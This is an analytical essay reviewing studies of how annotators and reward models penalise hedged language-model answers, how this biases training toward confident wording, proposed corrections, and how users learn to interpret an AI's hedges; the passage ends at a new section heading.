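Five models answered prompts asking for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice. Sometimes the models received no extra instruction. Other times they were told to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritative and persuasive, as if very knowledgeable. Two further instructions made the language simpler or more complex. Annotators saw the answers but not the instructions.

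Three separate groups of crowdworkers judged the 1,500 answers. One rated overall quality from 1 to 5, another looked for errors, and the third rated assertiveness and complexity. Because the instructions could change how many errors the answers actually contained, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, excluding those where the model refused the request.

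| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5 points |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16 points |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22 points |

The two groups ranked the answers in opposite orders. Crowdworkers reported the most factual errors in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. These rates imply that crowdworkers caught at most 57% of the errors in cautious answers and 9% of those in assertive ones, even if every error they reported was real. They also missed more misrepresentations of information from the prompt when the answer was assertive.

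The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they probably had little time. They earned £0.60 per pair, and their median pay of over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven types of error. Tone is much quicker to judge than accuracy. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues paired some answers with the wrong prompt. Annotators reported more factual errors in these answers, although being off topic doesn't make a statement less true. People who form a low opinion of an answer seem to then find more fault with it. This could explain the result for cautious answers even if all the annotators interpreted the hedges the same way.

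The evidence is weaker than one might expect from 1,500 answers, because the researchers' percentages fit samples of fewer than 60 answers per instruction: 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. With samples this small, the 17-point difference between the cautious and assertive gaps is a little over twice its standard error, and neither gap differs reliably from the one for ordinary answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could see each answer's tone, so they may have been more lenient with a false claim introduced by "it may be" than with the same claim stated flatly.

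### What else the cautious instruction changed

Under the cautious instruction, the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Refusing lowered quality scores more than any other type of error, so annotators could have disliked the cautious condition because of the refusals rather than the hedges. Hosking and colleagues therefore left refusals out of the error rates, and report that including them doesn't change the conclusions much. But leaving them out may also bias the comparison, because models instructed to act unsure probably refused harder requests more often. The remaining cautious answers would then deal with easier requests and should contain fewer errors.

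The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they had fewer chances to contain a mistake. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, and one with six has an 11% chance. That could account for much of the difference in the researchers' own counts. The smaller number of claims doesn't explain why crowdworkers reported more errors in the shorter answers, although Hosking and colleagues found that annotators generally preferred longer answers until they became repetitive.

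Sometimes the instruction changed the subject of the answer. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model normally gave a recipe. Under the cautious instruction, it claimed to know little about sloe gin, briefly described how ordinary gin is made, and suggested asking a friend. An annotator who marks this answer down is penalising the missing recipe rather than a hedge.

These problems also affect the study's best-known figure, a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality. Different people gave the two ratings, so the correlation can't come from individual annotators scoring both alike. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which causes which. For assertiveness, annotators rated how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a good answer is usually more persuasive than a bad one. Any refusals in the data would strengthen the correlation further, since a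 refusal is neither assertive nor very useful.

A newer experiment, *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), tested hedges more directly by having people decide whether to accept an AI partner's answers. In one condition, the AI hedged only its wrong answers, and acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%. Participants' ratings of the AI's confidence fell by 50 points, but their estimates of whether it was right fell by only 17, so people evidently carry only part of a perceived loss of confidence into their own verdicts. In another condition, the AI hedged when its own uncertainty was high, which put hedges on 29 wrong answers and 13 correct ones. None of the differences from unhedged answers was statistically significant in that condition, so the study doesn't establish how much a hedge harms a correct answer.

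### How far raters agree on tone

Annotators can penalise caution consistently only if they agree on which answers sound cautious. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had 14 coders rate the assertiveness of 800 texts from 0 to 10. The texts included newspaper comments, scientific findings and arguments written by language models. The correlation between each coder's ratings and the average rating ranged from 0.495 to 0.813, with a mean of 0.70.

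This sounds like good agreement, but each coder's own ratings are part of the average. If k coders rate every text and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, a coder's correlation with the average is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

With 14 coders and r at 0.70, ρ is about 0.46. If fewer coders rated each text, ρ is even lower, at about 0.37 for five coders per text. Correlations also ignore differences in level. If one coder rates every text two points higher than another, their ratings correlate perfectly even though they disagree about every text.

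The researchers then trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on such ratings and compared its scores with those of 467 Americans. Each person rated four explanations of why a political statement was true or false. Every explanation had an original version, a less assertive rewrite and a more assertive rewrite. The rank correlation between the model's scores and people's was 0.593 over all the explanations. It was 0.400 within the originals, 0.372 within the more assertive versions and only 0.048 within the less assertive ones. The model's scores distinguished cautious explanations from confident ones, but its ranking of the cautious explanations was almost unrelated to people's.

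Correlations usually fall when texts are similar in tone, but that applies to all three groups. People may disagree more about cautious texts, which would fit the wide spread of readings for most hedges. Or the model may be bad at scoring cautious texts. Some of its scores are strange. For example, it gives an assertiveness of 0 to an explanation that flatly asserts that a politician "did indeed" make a proposal. Choosing between these two possibilities would require comparing people's judgments with each other within each group.

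Other researchers already use the ratings as a standard. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) checks automatic tone scores against them. Its instructions for the scoring model also rank "likely" as more assertive than "probable", which assumes that readers agree on this order.

### Hedges in chosen and rejected answers

Experiments show how annotators judge answers that researchers have altered. To study ordinary preference data, Zhou and colleagues searched four public datasets for hedges and strengtheners, covering answers to questions, summaries, instructions and conversations with an assistant.

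| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts | Share of these texts that were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47% |
| With a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48% |

In every 10,000 pairs, about 447 chosen texts and 502 rejected texts contain a hedge. The difference is statistically significant but small. Strengtheners are also more common in rejected texts, and their relative difference is only slightly smaller.

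Zhou and colleagues also compared the three types of text directly. Annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with a strengthener. They chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. The researchers conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty but not towards certainty.

If 9% means nine percentage points, plain texts win 54.5% of their comparisons with hedged ones, which is a lead of 0.18 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. Optimisation can enlarge even this small lead. If τ, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 0.25, a model that started out hedging half the time would end up hedging about a third of the time. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested penalised hedges much more heavily than these counts suggest.

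The three comparisons are not quite consistent. If hedged and strengthened texts both trail plain ones by 0.18 points, they should score equally and each win half of the comparisons between them. Instead, the strengthened texts lead by 8%. This may be chance, because few pairs match a hedged text with a strengthened one, about one in 370 if the markers occur independently. Or the texts may differ in ways other than their markers.

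Plain and hedged answers probably differ in accuracy. Suppose annotators ignore tone, choose the correct answer when only one is correct, and otherwise choose at random. If 70% of plain answers and 61% of hedged ones are correct, the plain answers win 54.5% of the time, exactly the tilt in the data. Models hedge more when they are wrong. When Zhou and colleagues had language models answer multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers with a strengthener were correct, compared with 32% of those with a hedge. An accuracy gap in the preference datasets could therefore produce the whole tilt even if no annotator disliked hedges.

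A small preference for unhedged answers could also hide a stronger dislike of hedging. If models hedged mainly in their more careful and accurate answers, annotators would have to penalise hedges quite heavily to produce even a small preference. Measuring the penalty would require pairs of answers that are equally accurate and differ only in wording.

The counts show even less about whether annotators read hedges alike. Hedged texts would win 45.5% of the time if every annotator had the same mild bias against them and chose them at that rate. The result would be the same if 9% of annotators always rejected them, perhaps because they read "probably" as a low probability, and the other 91% chose at random.

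Zhou and colleagues developed their search patterns on models' answers to multiple-choice questions and warn that other material may need different patterns. A simple search can also count advice such as "you might enjoy the museum" as doubt. One of the four datasets has "Synthetic" in its name, so some of its labels may not come from people.

### Later datasets

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for patterns in seven datasets without deciding in advance what to count. For each pair of answers, they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and took the difference between the two lists. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference with about four features from a set of 32. A language model described the features in words, and a regression estimated how each one affected an answer's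 chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 points |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertain or deflecting, not direct | −14 points |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 points |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions, not uncertainty or neutrality | −8 points |
| Reddit | Definitive answer | +8 points |
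| PKU-SafeRLHF | Definitive answer or guidance, not hedging or refusing | +9 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Hedging and tentative language, not assertive statements | +3 points |
| Community Alignment | Answer depends on personal circumstances | +1 point |

A change of −14 points means that answers with the feature win about 43% of the time, and their rivals 57%. The penalties in the first three rows are therefore larger than the one Zhou and colleagues found. Their four datasets also included HH-RLHF, so the labels behind that row partly overlap with theirs. The other rows come from new data, and their results don't all go in the same direction. PRISM participants disliked answers that offered uncertainty in place of information, but also definitive opinions, often on subjects such as abortion and religion.

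Most of these features mix hedging with not answering. "Columbus was probably born in Genoa" is a hedged answer, but "I'm not sure where Columbus was born" doesn't answer the question, and annotators have good reason to reject it. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, where a well-placed hedge would be most useful. Their results are good evidence that annotators dislike evasion, but weaker evidence that they dislike hedged answers.

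Community Alignment records which annotator gave each label, so the researchers could also estimate how much each feature's effect varied between people. They measured this as a standard deviation in log-odds, the scale of Bradley–Terry scores. The feature in the last row of the table is not among the five that divided annotators most or the five that divided them least, so its standard deviation is between about 0.08 and 0.21. At 0.21, a typical annotator's chance of choosing such an answer would move from 50% to about 55% or 45%. The average effect is close to zero, so some annotators probably like this kind of qualification and others dislike it. The feature therefore adds variance with hardly any bias, although "it depends on your budget" is a different sort of hedge from "probably".

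Experiments with AI judges can hold accuracy constant more easily. Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, gave a language model pairs of equally correct answers that differed only in style. It chose the assertive answer in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs, yet showed no meaningful preference when it scored answers one at a time. A very slight preference can decide nearly every tie when a judge has to pick a winner. Not all AI judges favour assertive answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset in which GPT-4V, another OpenAI model, had judged answers about images. The preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected answers of similar length.

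## How reward models score hedged answers

Zhou and colleagues found a slight preference for plain texts over hedged ones in four public datasets, so a reward model trained on them should score plain answers slightly higher. To check, they tested a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on those datasets. The questions asked for the capitals of countries, and the responses used 30 phrasings that language models often produce, such as "I think it's".

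| Response | Average score | Chance that a plain statement beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 50% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 96% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 99.7% |

The last column applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the average scores. The labels imply that plain texts should score about 0.18 points higher than hedged ones, but the reward model scored them 5.89 points higher. With τ at 1, a language model that initially hedged in half of its answers would end up hedging in about 0.3% of them.

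The penalty for expressing doubt may be smaller than the hedges' full deficit against plain statements. The paper describes the responses as markers alone, so the model apparently scored "I think it's" without the name of a capital after it. Strengtheners also scored 3.21 points below plain statements although they express no doubt, so much of the hedges' deficit may be a penalty on any opening marker. The 2.68-point gap between strengtheners and hedges is a better estimate of the penalty for doubt, and it would still give the strengthener a 94% chance of being preferred to the hedge.

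Zhou and colleagues also compared models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families at different stages of training. Before training on human feedback, the models produced more hedges than strengtheners, and afterwards they produced more strengtheners. A penalty on hedges in the reward models would cause this shift, but the companies used their own reward models, which this study didn't test.

### Confidence given as a number

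A low score for "I think" could reflect how annotators read the phrase, but a numerical confidence rating leaves much less to interpret. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench, with a prompt that explained the 0-to-10 scale. They drew high values (7 to 10) and low values (0 to 3) at random, so the numbers carried no information about the answers.

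When two copies of an answer differed only in their numerical confidence rating, reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether annotators had originally chosen or rejected the answer. When the chosen answer had a low rating and the rejected one a high rating, the models scored the rejected answer higher far more often than they did without ratings. Preference datasets rarely contain such ratings, so the models had probably learned to give confident wording higher scores and did the same with confidence ratings.

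Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model on four versions of each pair, with high and low confidence attached to both answers, by minimising

$$-\ln\sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen, high}} - r_{\text{chosen, low}}\big) - \ln\sigma\big(r_{\text{rejected, low}} - r_{\text{rejected, high}}\big)$$

The formula rewards high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. After retraining, the model scored rejected answers higher when they came with low confidence, and it ranked answers without confidence numbers about as well as before. But a rejected answer may be correct. If an annotator picked the better organised of two correct answers, the formula still rewards low confidence on the other. The researchers used only pairs with clearly different scores, which should make such cases rarer.

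The other correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during the training of the language model. It removes the confidence line, scores the bare answer as r̂, and compares this with m, a running average of recent scores. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the new reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - m)(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose m is 2. An answer that scores 3 gets 3.8 with a confidence of 0.9 and 2.4 with a confidence of 0.2. An answer that scores 1 gets 0.2 with a confidence of 0.9 and 1.6 with a confidence of 0.2, so a poor answer gets more when its confidence is low.

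The formula has two weaknesses. First, the reward is linear in s, so the best choice of s is always 0 or 1. If a language model has a 70% chance of scoring one point above the average and a 30% chance of scoring one point below it, it gets the highest expected reward by claiming complete confidence, whereas a squared-error penalty would favour a confidence of 0.7. Second, the running average mixes scores from different prompts, but Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt. If every answer to some question happens to score highly, the formula will encourage confidence even in the wrong answers.

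Both corrections nevertheless reduced calibration error. These results are for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answering common-sense questions without writing out its reasoning. AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Training | Calibration error | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before human feedback | 20.8 points | 71.8% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary reward | 17.3 points | 76.4% | 0.58 |
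| Retrained reward model | 12.1 points | 77.1% | 0.56 |
| Adjusted reward | 4.6 points | 77.0% | 0.58 |

The paper reports that the corrections also improved AUROC consistently, but they didn't here. Confidence came closer to accuracy on average, but it didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better.

A version for direct preference optimisation did better. On school maths problems with written reasoning, it lowered the calibration error of Mistral 7B, another small open model, from 41.8 to 18.9 points and raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72. Ordinary preference optimisation on the same dataset lowered the error only to 34.6 points and raised AUROC only to 0.60, so most of the gain came from the pairs with high and low confidence.

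### The same answer with and without a hedge

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a hedge from that of a wrong answer by scoring the same answer both as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They used more than 27,000 questions from four tests of knowledge and reasoning. They tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested and four newer, much stronger ones.

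All five reward models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged. The strongest model, an 8-billion-parameter one from the Skywork series, scored the hedged version higher for only 0.7% of wrong answers to maths problems. The one exception among the 20 combinations of model and test was a model from the Allen Institute for AI on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options. It scored the hedged version higher for 62.6% of the wrong answers in that test.

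The hedge could also make a correct answer score lower than a wrong one. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the maths problems, the strongest Skywork model chose the hedged correct answer over a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Training a language model on these scores would often reward confident wrong answers over hedged correct ones.

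The penalty for hedging barely depended on whether the reward model could answer the question. On MMLU, a test of academic subjects, another Skywork model scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version for 99.8% of the questions it ranked correctly and 98.7% of those it ranked wrongly. The Allen Institute's model again differed on PlausibleQA, where it scored the direct version higher for 84.6% of the questions it ranked correctly but only 23.5% of those it ranked wrongly.

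The OpenAssistant model favored direct answers much less strongly here than in the earlier probe. It scored the direct version of a correct answer higher in 49% to 79% of cases, depending on the test and on whether it had ranked the answers correctly. The questions differed, but these responses contained actual answers, which supports the suspicion that scoring fragments exaggerated the penalty for hedging.

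However, Fein and colleagues tested only one hedged opening, which expresses doubt twice, so their results may not apply to a single "probably". The hedge also adds seven words, and length may account for a small part of the effect, since the same paper reports that the four newer models penalised long correct answers to maths problems.

### An ideal order without distances

Fein and colleagues judge reward models against an ideal order. With C for a correct answer, W for a wrong one and H for an added hedge, it is

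$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}H) \ge r(W{+}H) \ge r(W)$$

Ranking a correct unqualified answer above a correct hedged one seems right for arithmetic, since a solved sum leaves no doubt to report. It is less convincing for a question like Columbus's birthplace, where the evidence leaves some doubt even if Genoa is correct. There, the ranking would reward a confident guess that happened to be right over an accurate account of the evidence.

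The order also assumes that someone knows which answer is correct, whereas a language model has to decide whether to hedge without an answer key. If its answer has a probability p of being correct, hedging raises the expected reward only when

$$(1-p)\,\big[r(W{+}H) - r(W)\big] > p\,\big[r(C) - r(C{+}H)\big]$$

The left side is the reward gained by hedging when the answer is wrong, and the right side is the reward lost by hedging when it is correct. If the two differences in square brackets are equal, hedging raises the expected reward only when the answer is more likely wrong than right. If the left difference is four times the right one, hedging raises it for any answer with less than an 80% chance of being correct. If wrong answers score the same with or without a hedge, which the ideal order allows, hedging never raises the expected reward. A reward model could therefore satisfy the order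 perfectly and still train a language model never to hedge.

How far apart the scores should be depends on how people read the hedge. Suppose the reward is minus the squared error, and readers take a plain answer to mean 100% and a hedge to mean h. The hedge then scores better on average than a plain answer when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is below (1+h)/2. Ruth reads "probably" as 85% and Daniel reads it as 55%, so the threshold is 92.5% for her and 77.5% for him. They accept the same order of the four answers but need different distances between the scores. Since the test checks only the order, it is fair to both of them but can't detect their disagreement.

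### Removing the hedging direction

A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, called an activation, which the last part of the network converts into a score. Fein and colleagues looked for the change a hedge produces in this list. They ran at least 500 questions from each test through a model, with hedged and direct answers, averaged the activations for each type, and subtracted the direct average from the hedged one. They rescaled the difference to a length of 1 to get the hedging direction, p.

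For a new answer with activation h, the product p·h measures how far the activation extends in that direction. The researchers subtract this part and let the model score what is left:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

In this example, activations have two numbers instead of hundreds or thousands, and the score is the first number. If the hedged average is (2, 5) and the direct average is (5, 1), the difference is (−3, 4). Dividing the difference by its length, 5, gives p = (−0.6, 0.8).

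| Answer | Activation | Score | After subtraction | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, direct | (5, 1) | 5 | (3.68, 2.76) | 3.68 |
| Correct, hedged | (2, 5) | 2 | (3.68, 2.76) | 3.68 |
| Wrong, direct | (3, 0) | 3 | (1.92, 1.44) | 1.92 |

Before the subtraction, the hedged correct answer scores 2 and the direct wrong one scores 3. After it, the hedged correct answer scores 3.68 and the direct wrong one 1.92, although the procedure uses no information about which answer is correct. The two correct answers tie because, in this example, the hedge changes the activation by exactly the average difference. Real pairs deviate from the average, so some preference remains.

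The method worked well on the test questions. A negative loss in the table means that hedging a correct answer made the model choose it more often, so the correction went slightly too far.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | After subtraction | Wrong MMLU answers where the hedged version wins | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 9.4 points | −3.6 points | 38% | 49% |
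| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 points | 3% | 83% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 points | 6% | 70% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 points | 28% | 80% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 points | 2% | 47% |

The remaining preference was mostly sensible. When a model had ranked the answers to a question correctly, it still tended to score the direct version of the correct answer higher. When it had ranked them wrongly, it scored the hedged version higher in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test. The models evidently had some information about which questions they could answer, but the penalty on hedges had hidden it.

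A simple classifier could tell hedged answers from direct ones using the activations, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 1.00. After the researchers removed a single direction, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance, which explains why one subtraction is enough for this hedge. Other hedges, such as "probably" or "it's possible that", may change activations in a different direction.

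There is some evidence that the correction affects other wording too. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, it changed the top-ranked answer in 257 comparisons. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty expressed in each answer on a scale from 1 to 10, and the new top-ranked answers averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the previous ones.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at about 70%, but for one Skywork model, the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers fell from 20.2 to 5.2 points. These scores would change the language model much less during training unless the developer also cut τ to about a quarter of its previous value.

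Removing a direction can also discard useful information. In another experiment, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and checked whether the label each model scored highest matched its ability to answer the question. For one Skywork model, removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the strongest Skywork model, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, although removing only half of each component left the correlation unchanged. The right amount to remove therefore varies between models, and a developer needs questions with known answers to find it.

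### Changing the training data

Another way to correct a reward model is to train it on new pairs. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) for several biases, including a bias towards vagueness. They use "vagueness" to mean making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. This is different from hedging, since a sentence like "Exercise supports health" is vague but contains no hedge.

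A language model rewrote an answer to each of 100 mostly scientific questions to make it vaguer, then rewrote the vague version to make it specific again. The comparison was between these two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Four reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time and disagreed with the majority of human judges in more than half of cases. The judges were three of the paper's authors, so they knew what the study was about.

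A language model trained with a reward model that penalises hedges and favours vagueness could learn to replace "probably in Genoa" with "somewhere in Italy". Both hedges and vague claims lower the risk of being caught in an error, but only vague claims earn a higher score.

To correct the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing pairs in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vaguer, and kept the original label. After training on 1,000 such pairs, the models chose the vague version 29.8 percentage points less often and disagreed with the human majority 22.7 points less often. With only 100 questions, the true reduction in disagreement could be anywhere from about 9 to 36 points. Their RewardBench scores hardly changed.

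This method, applied to hedges, would make rejected answers sound more certain to teach the model that certainty doesn't guarantee quality. But certainty would then lower an answer's score even when the evidence justified being certain. Leng and colleagues' four-way pairs avoid this problem because the level of confidence they reward depends on the answer.

Training data can also accidentally change how a reward model treats hedges. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, a study of how reward models learn to prefer harmful advice, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained a Skywork model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers as a harmless control, with the politer answer marked as chosen. Nobody had labelled hedges, but the chosen answers happened to contain 37% more of them. After training, the model favoured hedged answers more. On 799 other pairs, the correlation between the difference in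 hedges and the difference in scores rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

The experiment doesn't isolate hedging, since the chosen answers were also 29% longer and often contained exclamation marks. The higher correlation also may not mean that each hedge earned a bigger bonus. Training shrank the standard deviation of the score differences from 13.3 to 2.3 points, which alone would have raised the correlation to roughly 0.4 if each hedge had kept the same effect on the score. It is safer to conclude that hedges gained influence relative to everything else in the answers. The retrained reward model of Leng and colleagues is stronger evidence that data can reverse a bias. On rejected answers, it switched from favouring high confidence to favouring low confidence.

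### Could differing readings explain the penalty?

These tests measure an average bias in scores but don't show that differences in how annotators read hedges caused it. Such differences can produce a preference for plain statements, mainly when the claim is nearly certain. The penalty that Fein and colleagues found also applied to wrong answers and to questions the models couldn't answer. Reward models also favoured high confidence when it was given as a number, which leaves readers little to disagree about. Both results fit a general preference for confident answers better than they fit differences in how annotators read hedges.

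Differing readings of hedging words could explain why reward models penalise hedged answers, because a reward model can apply what it learned from one kind of claim to others. If annotators rejected "probably" mostly in answers that were almost certainly true, the model might have learned that hedged answers are worse in general. Researchers can't tell from the reward models' scores whether this happened. They would need to ask annotators what the hedges mean to them, train one reward model on labels from people who think the hedges express a high probability and another on labels from people who think they express a low one, and compare how much each model penalises hedges. If both penalised hedges equally, differing readings would be an unlikely cause.

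## How users learn what one model's hedges mean: a trivia game

Annotators judge a hedged answer, but users have to decide whether to act on it, and some later find out whether it was right. Zhou and colleagues, who found that a reward model gave low scores to phrases like "I think it's", also studied how people act on such phrases. They had Americans play a trivia game with an imaginary AI assistant called Marvin.

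Each question asked for the capital of a country that few participants would know, such as Palau. Participants could rely on Marvin's answer or choose to look up the capital later. In the first version of the game, 25 people each answered 106 questions and saw only the beginning of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...", so they had to decide mostly from the phrase.

Participants relied on Marvin 86% of the time after a plain statement, 89% after a strengthener and 10% after a hedge. They therefore treated a plain statement almost the same as an explicit claim of certainty. Most of the hedges expressed doubt twice, as in "I'm not sure, maybe it's", which makes the agreement about them less impressive. Participants were much more divided over milder hedges and phrases that mix a hedge with a strengthener.

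| Beginning of Marvin's reply | Participants who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I'm somewhat confident it's" | 36% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly certain it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly confident it's" | 72% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |

"I'm pretty sure it's" split the participants 13 to 12. With 25 choices per phrase, each percentage has a standard error of up to 10 points, so small differences mean little. For example, "I'm not confident, maybe it's" got 20%, while "I am not confident, maybe it's", which appears twice in the paper's table, got 0% and 8%. But the 44-point gap between "likely" and "probable" is too large to be noise, which is surprising for near-synonyms.

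### Fifty rounds with feedback

In the other versions of the game, participants saw Marvin's full answer and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had chosen well. Relying on a correct answer earned one point, relying on a wrong one cost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. Someone who thinks an answer has a probability p of being correct can therefore expect to score

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

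by relying on it, and should do so whenever p is above 50%. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a participant who always relied on him would end with zero points.

Three groups of 25 people played. For the first group, Marvin attached strengtheners to correct answers and hedges to wrong ones throughout. For the other two groups, Marvin broke this rule five times in the first 20 rounds and then followed it for the remaining 30. Accuracy in the table is the share of rounds in which participants relied on Marvin's answer when it was correct or looked up the answer when Marvin's was wrong.

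| Condition | Exceptions in the first 20 rounds | Accuracy, first 20 rounds | Accuracy, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | None | 97% over all 50 rounds | 97% over all 50 rounds |
| Overconfident | Five wrong answers with strengtheners | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | Five correct answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

In the calibrated condition, reliance on hedged answers fell from 7% in the early rounds to about 1% after 20 rounds, and reliance on strengtheners rose from 94% to 99%. People recovered completely from early underconfidence but not from early overconfidence. Zhou and colleagues don't establish why, but perhaps losing a point is more memorable than failing to gain one.

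The paper describes the early behaviour in the overconfident condition as overreliance, because participants relied on 81% of the answers with strengtheners when only 66% of these were correct. Under the scoring rule, however, an answer with a 66% chance of being correct is always worth relying on. Participants who relied on a random 66% of these answers, to match the success rate, would have scored less. The lasting drop in accuracy is better evidence of harm than the early reliance.

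The paper also reports that early overconfidence changed how people treated hedges, since they relied on 9% of hedged answers, compared with 3% "in the control setting". But its table gives 9.5% for the control group. The 3% may come from the calibrated game, where 7% for 20 rounds and 1% for 30 average about 3%. If so, the effect may be real, but the comparison is with people who had seen a reliable Marvin rather than people who had seen no answers.

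Two features of the study make learning look easier than it would be with a real model. The researchers dropped the worst-scoring 20% of participants to exclude careless ones, which would also exclude slow learners. And in the calibrated condition, hedged answers were never correct, so participants had to learn only that a hedge means "wrong". This is much quicker than learning that a word means 70%, for example. Of the hedged answers that Zhou and colleagues collected from real models, 32% were correct.

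### Why feedback brings readers together

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it says "probably". Ruth starts out reading the word as 85% and Daniel as 55%, each about as firmly as if they had already checked ten answers. Ruth therefore starts with the equivalent of 8.5 correct answers out of ten, and Daniel with 5.5. Both then check the same new answers and add the results to their totals.

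| "Probably" answers checked | Correct | Ruth's reading | Daniel's reading | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| 10 | 7 | 77.5% | 62.5% | 15 points |
| 50 | 35 | 72.5% | 67.5% | 5 points |

After n checked answers, the gap between the two users' readings is 30 × 10/(10 + n) points. Neither user needs to know the other's reading, because both move towards 70% as they see the same outcomes. If they never learn the outcomes, n stays at zero and the gap stays at 30 points.

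Li and Steyvers (2026) measured this kind of learning directly in *Learning to Trust*, using numerical confidence. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw which colour an AI said was most numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours were in fact equally common, so only the AI's confidence could help. Each of the 200 participants saw one of four versions of the AI. Among those who saw a consistently overconfident version, accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten.

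The researchers model a participant's estimate v of the AI's chance of being right as

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where c is the stated confidence, b is the participant's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to its confidence. After each trial, trust changes by α(g − v), where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is a learning rate. Sensitivity changes in a similar way.

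With the overconfident AI, b started at 0.62, so participants took a stated 50% to mean a 65% chance of being right. If such an answer was wrong, the fitted learning rate of 0.46 lowered b by 0.30, and the next stated 50% meant 58%. By the last trial, b was −1.9 and a stated 50% meant 13%. Without an outcome there is no g, so the model cannot update b. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed or absent.

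Annotators usually choose an answer and move on to the next pair without being told how often the answers with "probably" were correct. Some look up facts, but the crowdworkers who searched for errors in cautious and assertive answers typically had less than three minutes per pair. An annotator could therefore label thousands of pairs without changing how they interpret "probably".

A developer could give annotators feedback through a game like Marvin's before they start. Zhou and colleagues suggest something similar for measuring how people in a particular setting rely on a model's phrases. Playing the game would reduce disagreement among annotators, but it would also teach them the model's current usage, which may be poor. If the model is right only 40% of the time when it says "probably", annotators will learn to read the word as 40%. Their labels will then be more consistent, but they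 won't reflect how a new user reads the answer.

### Adapting to a speaker

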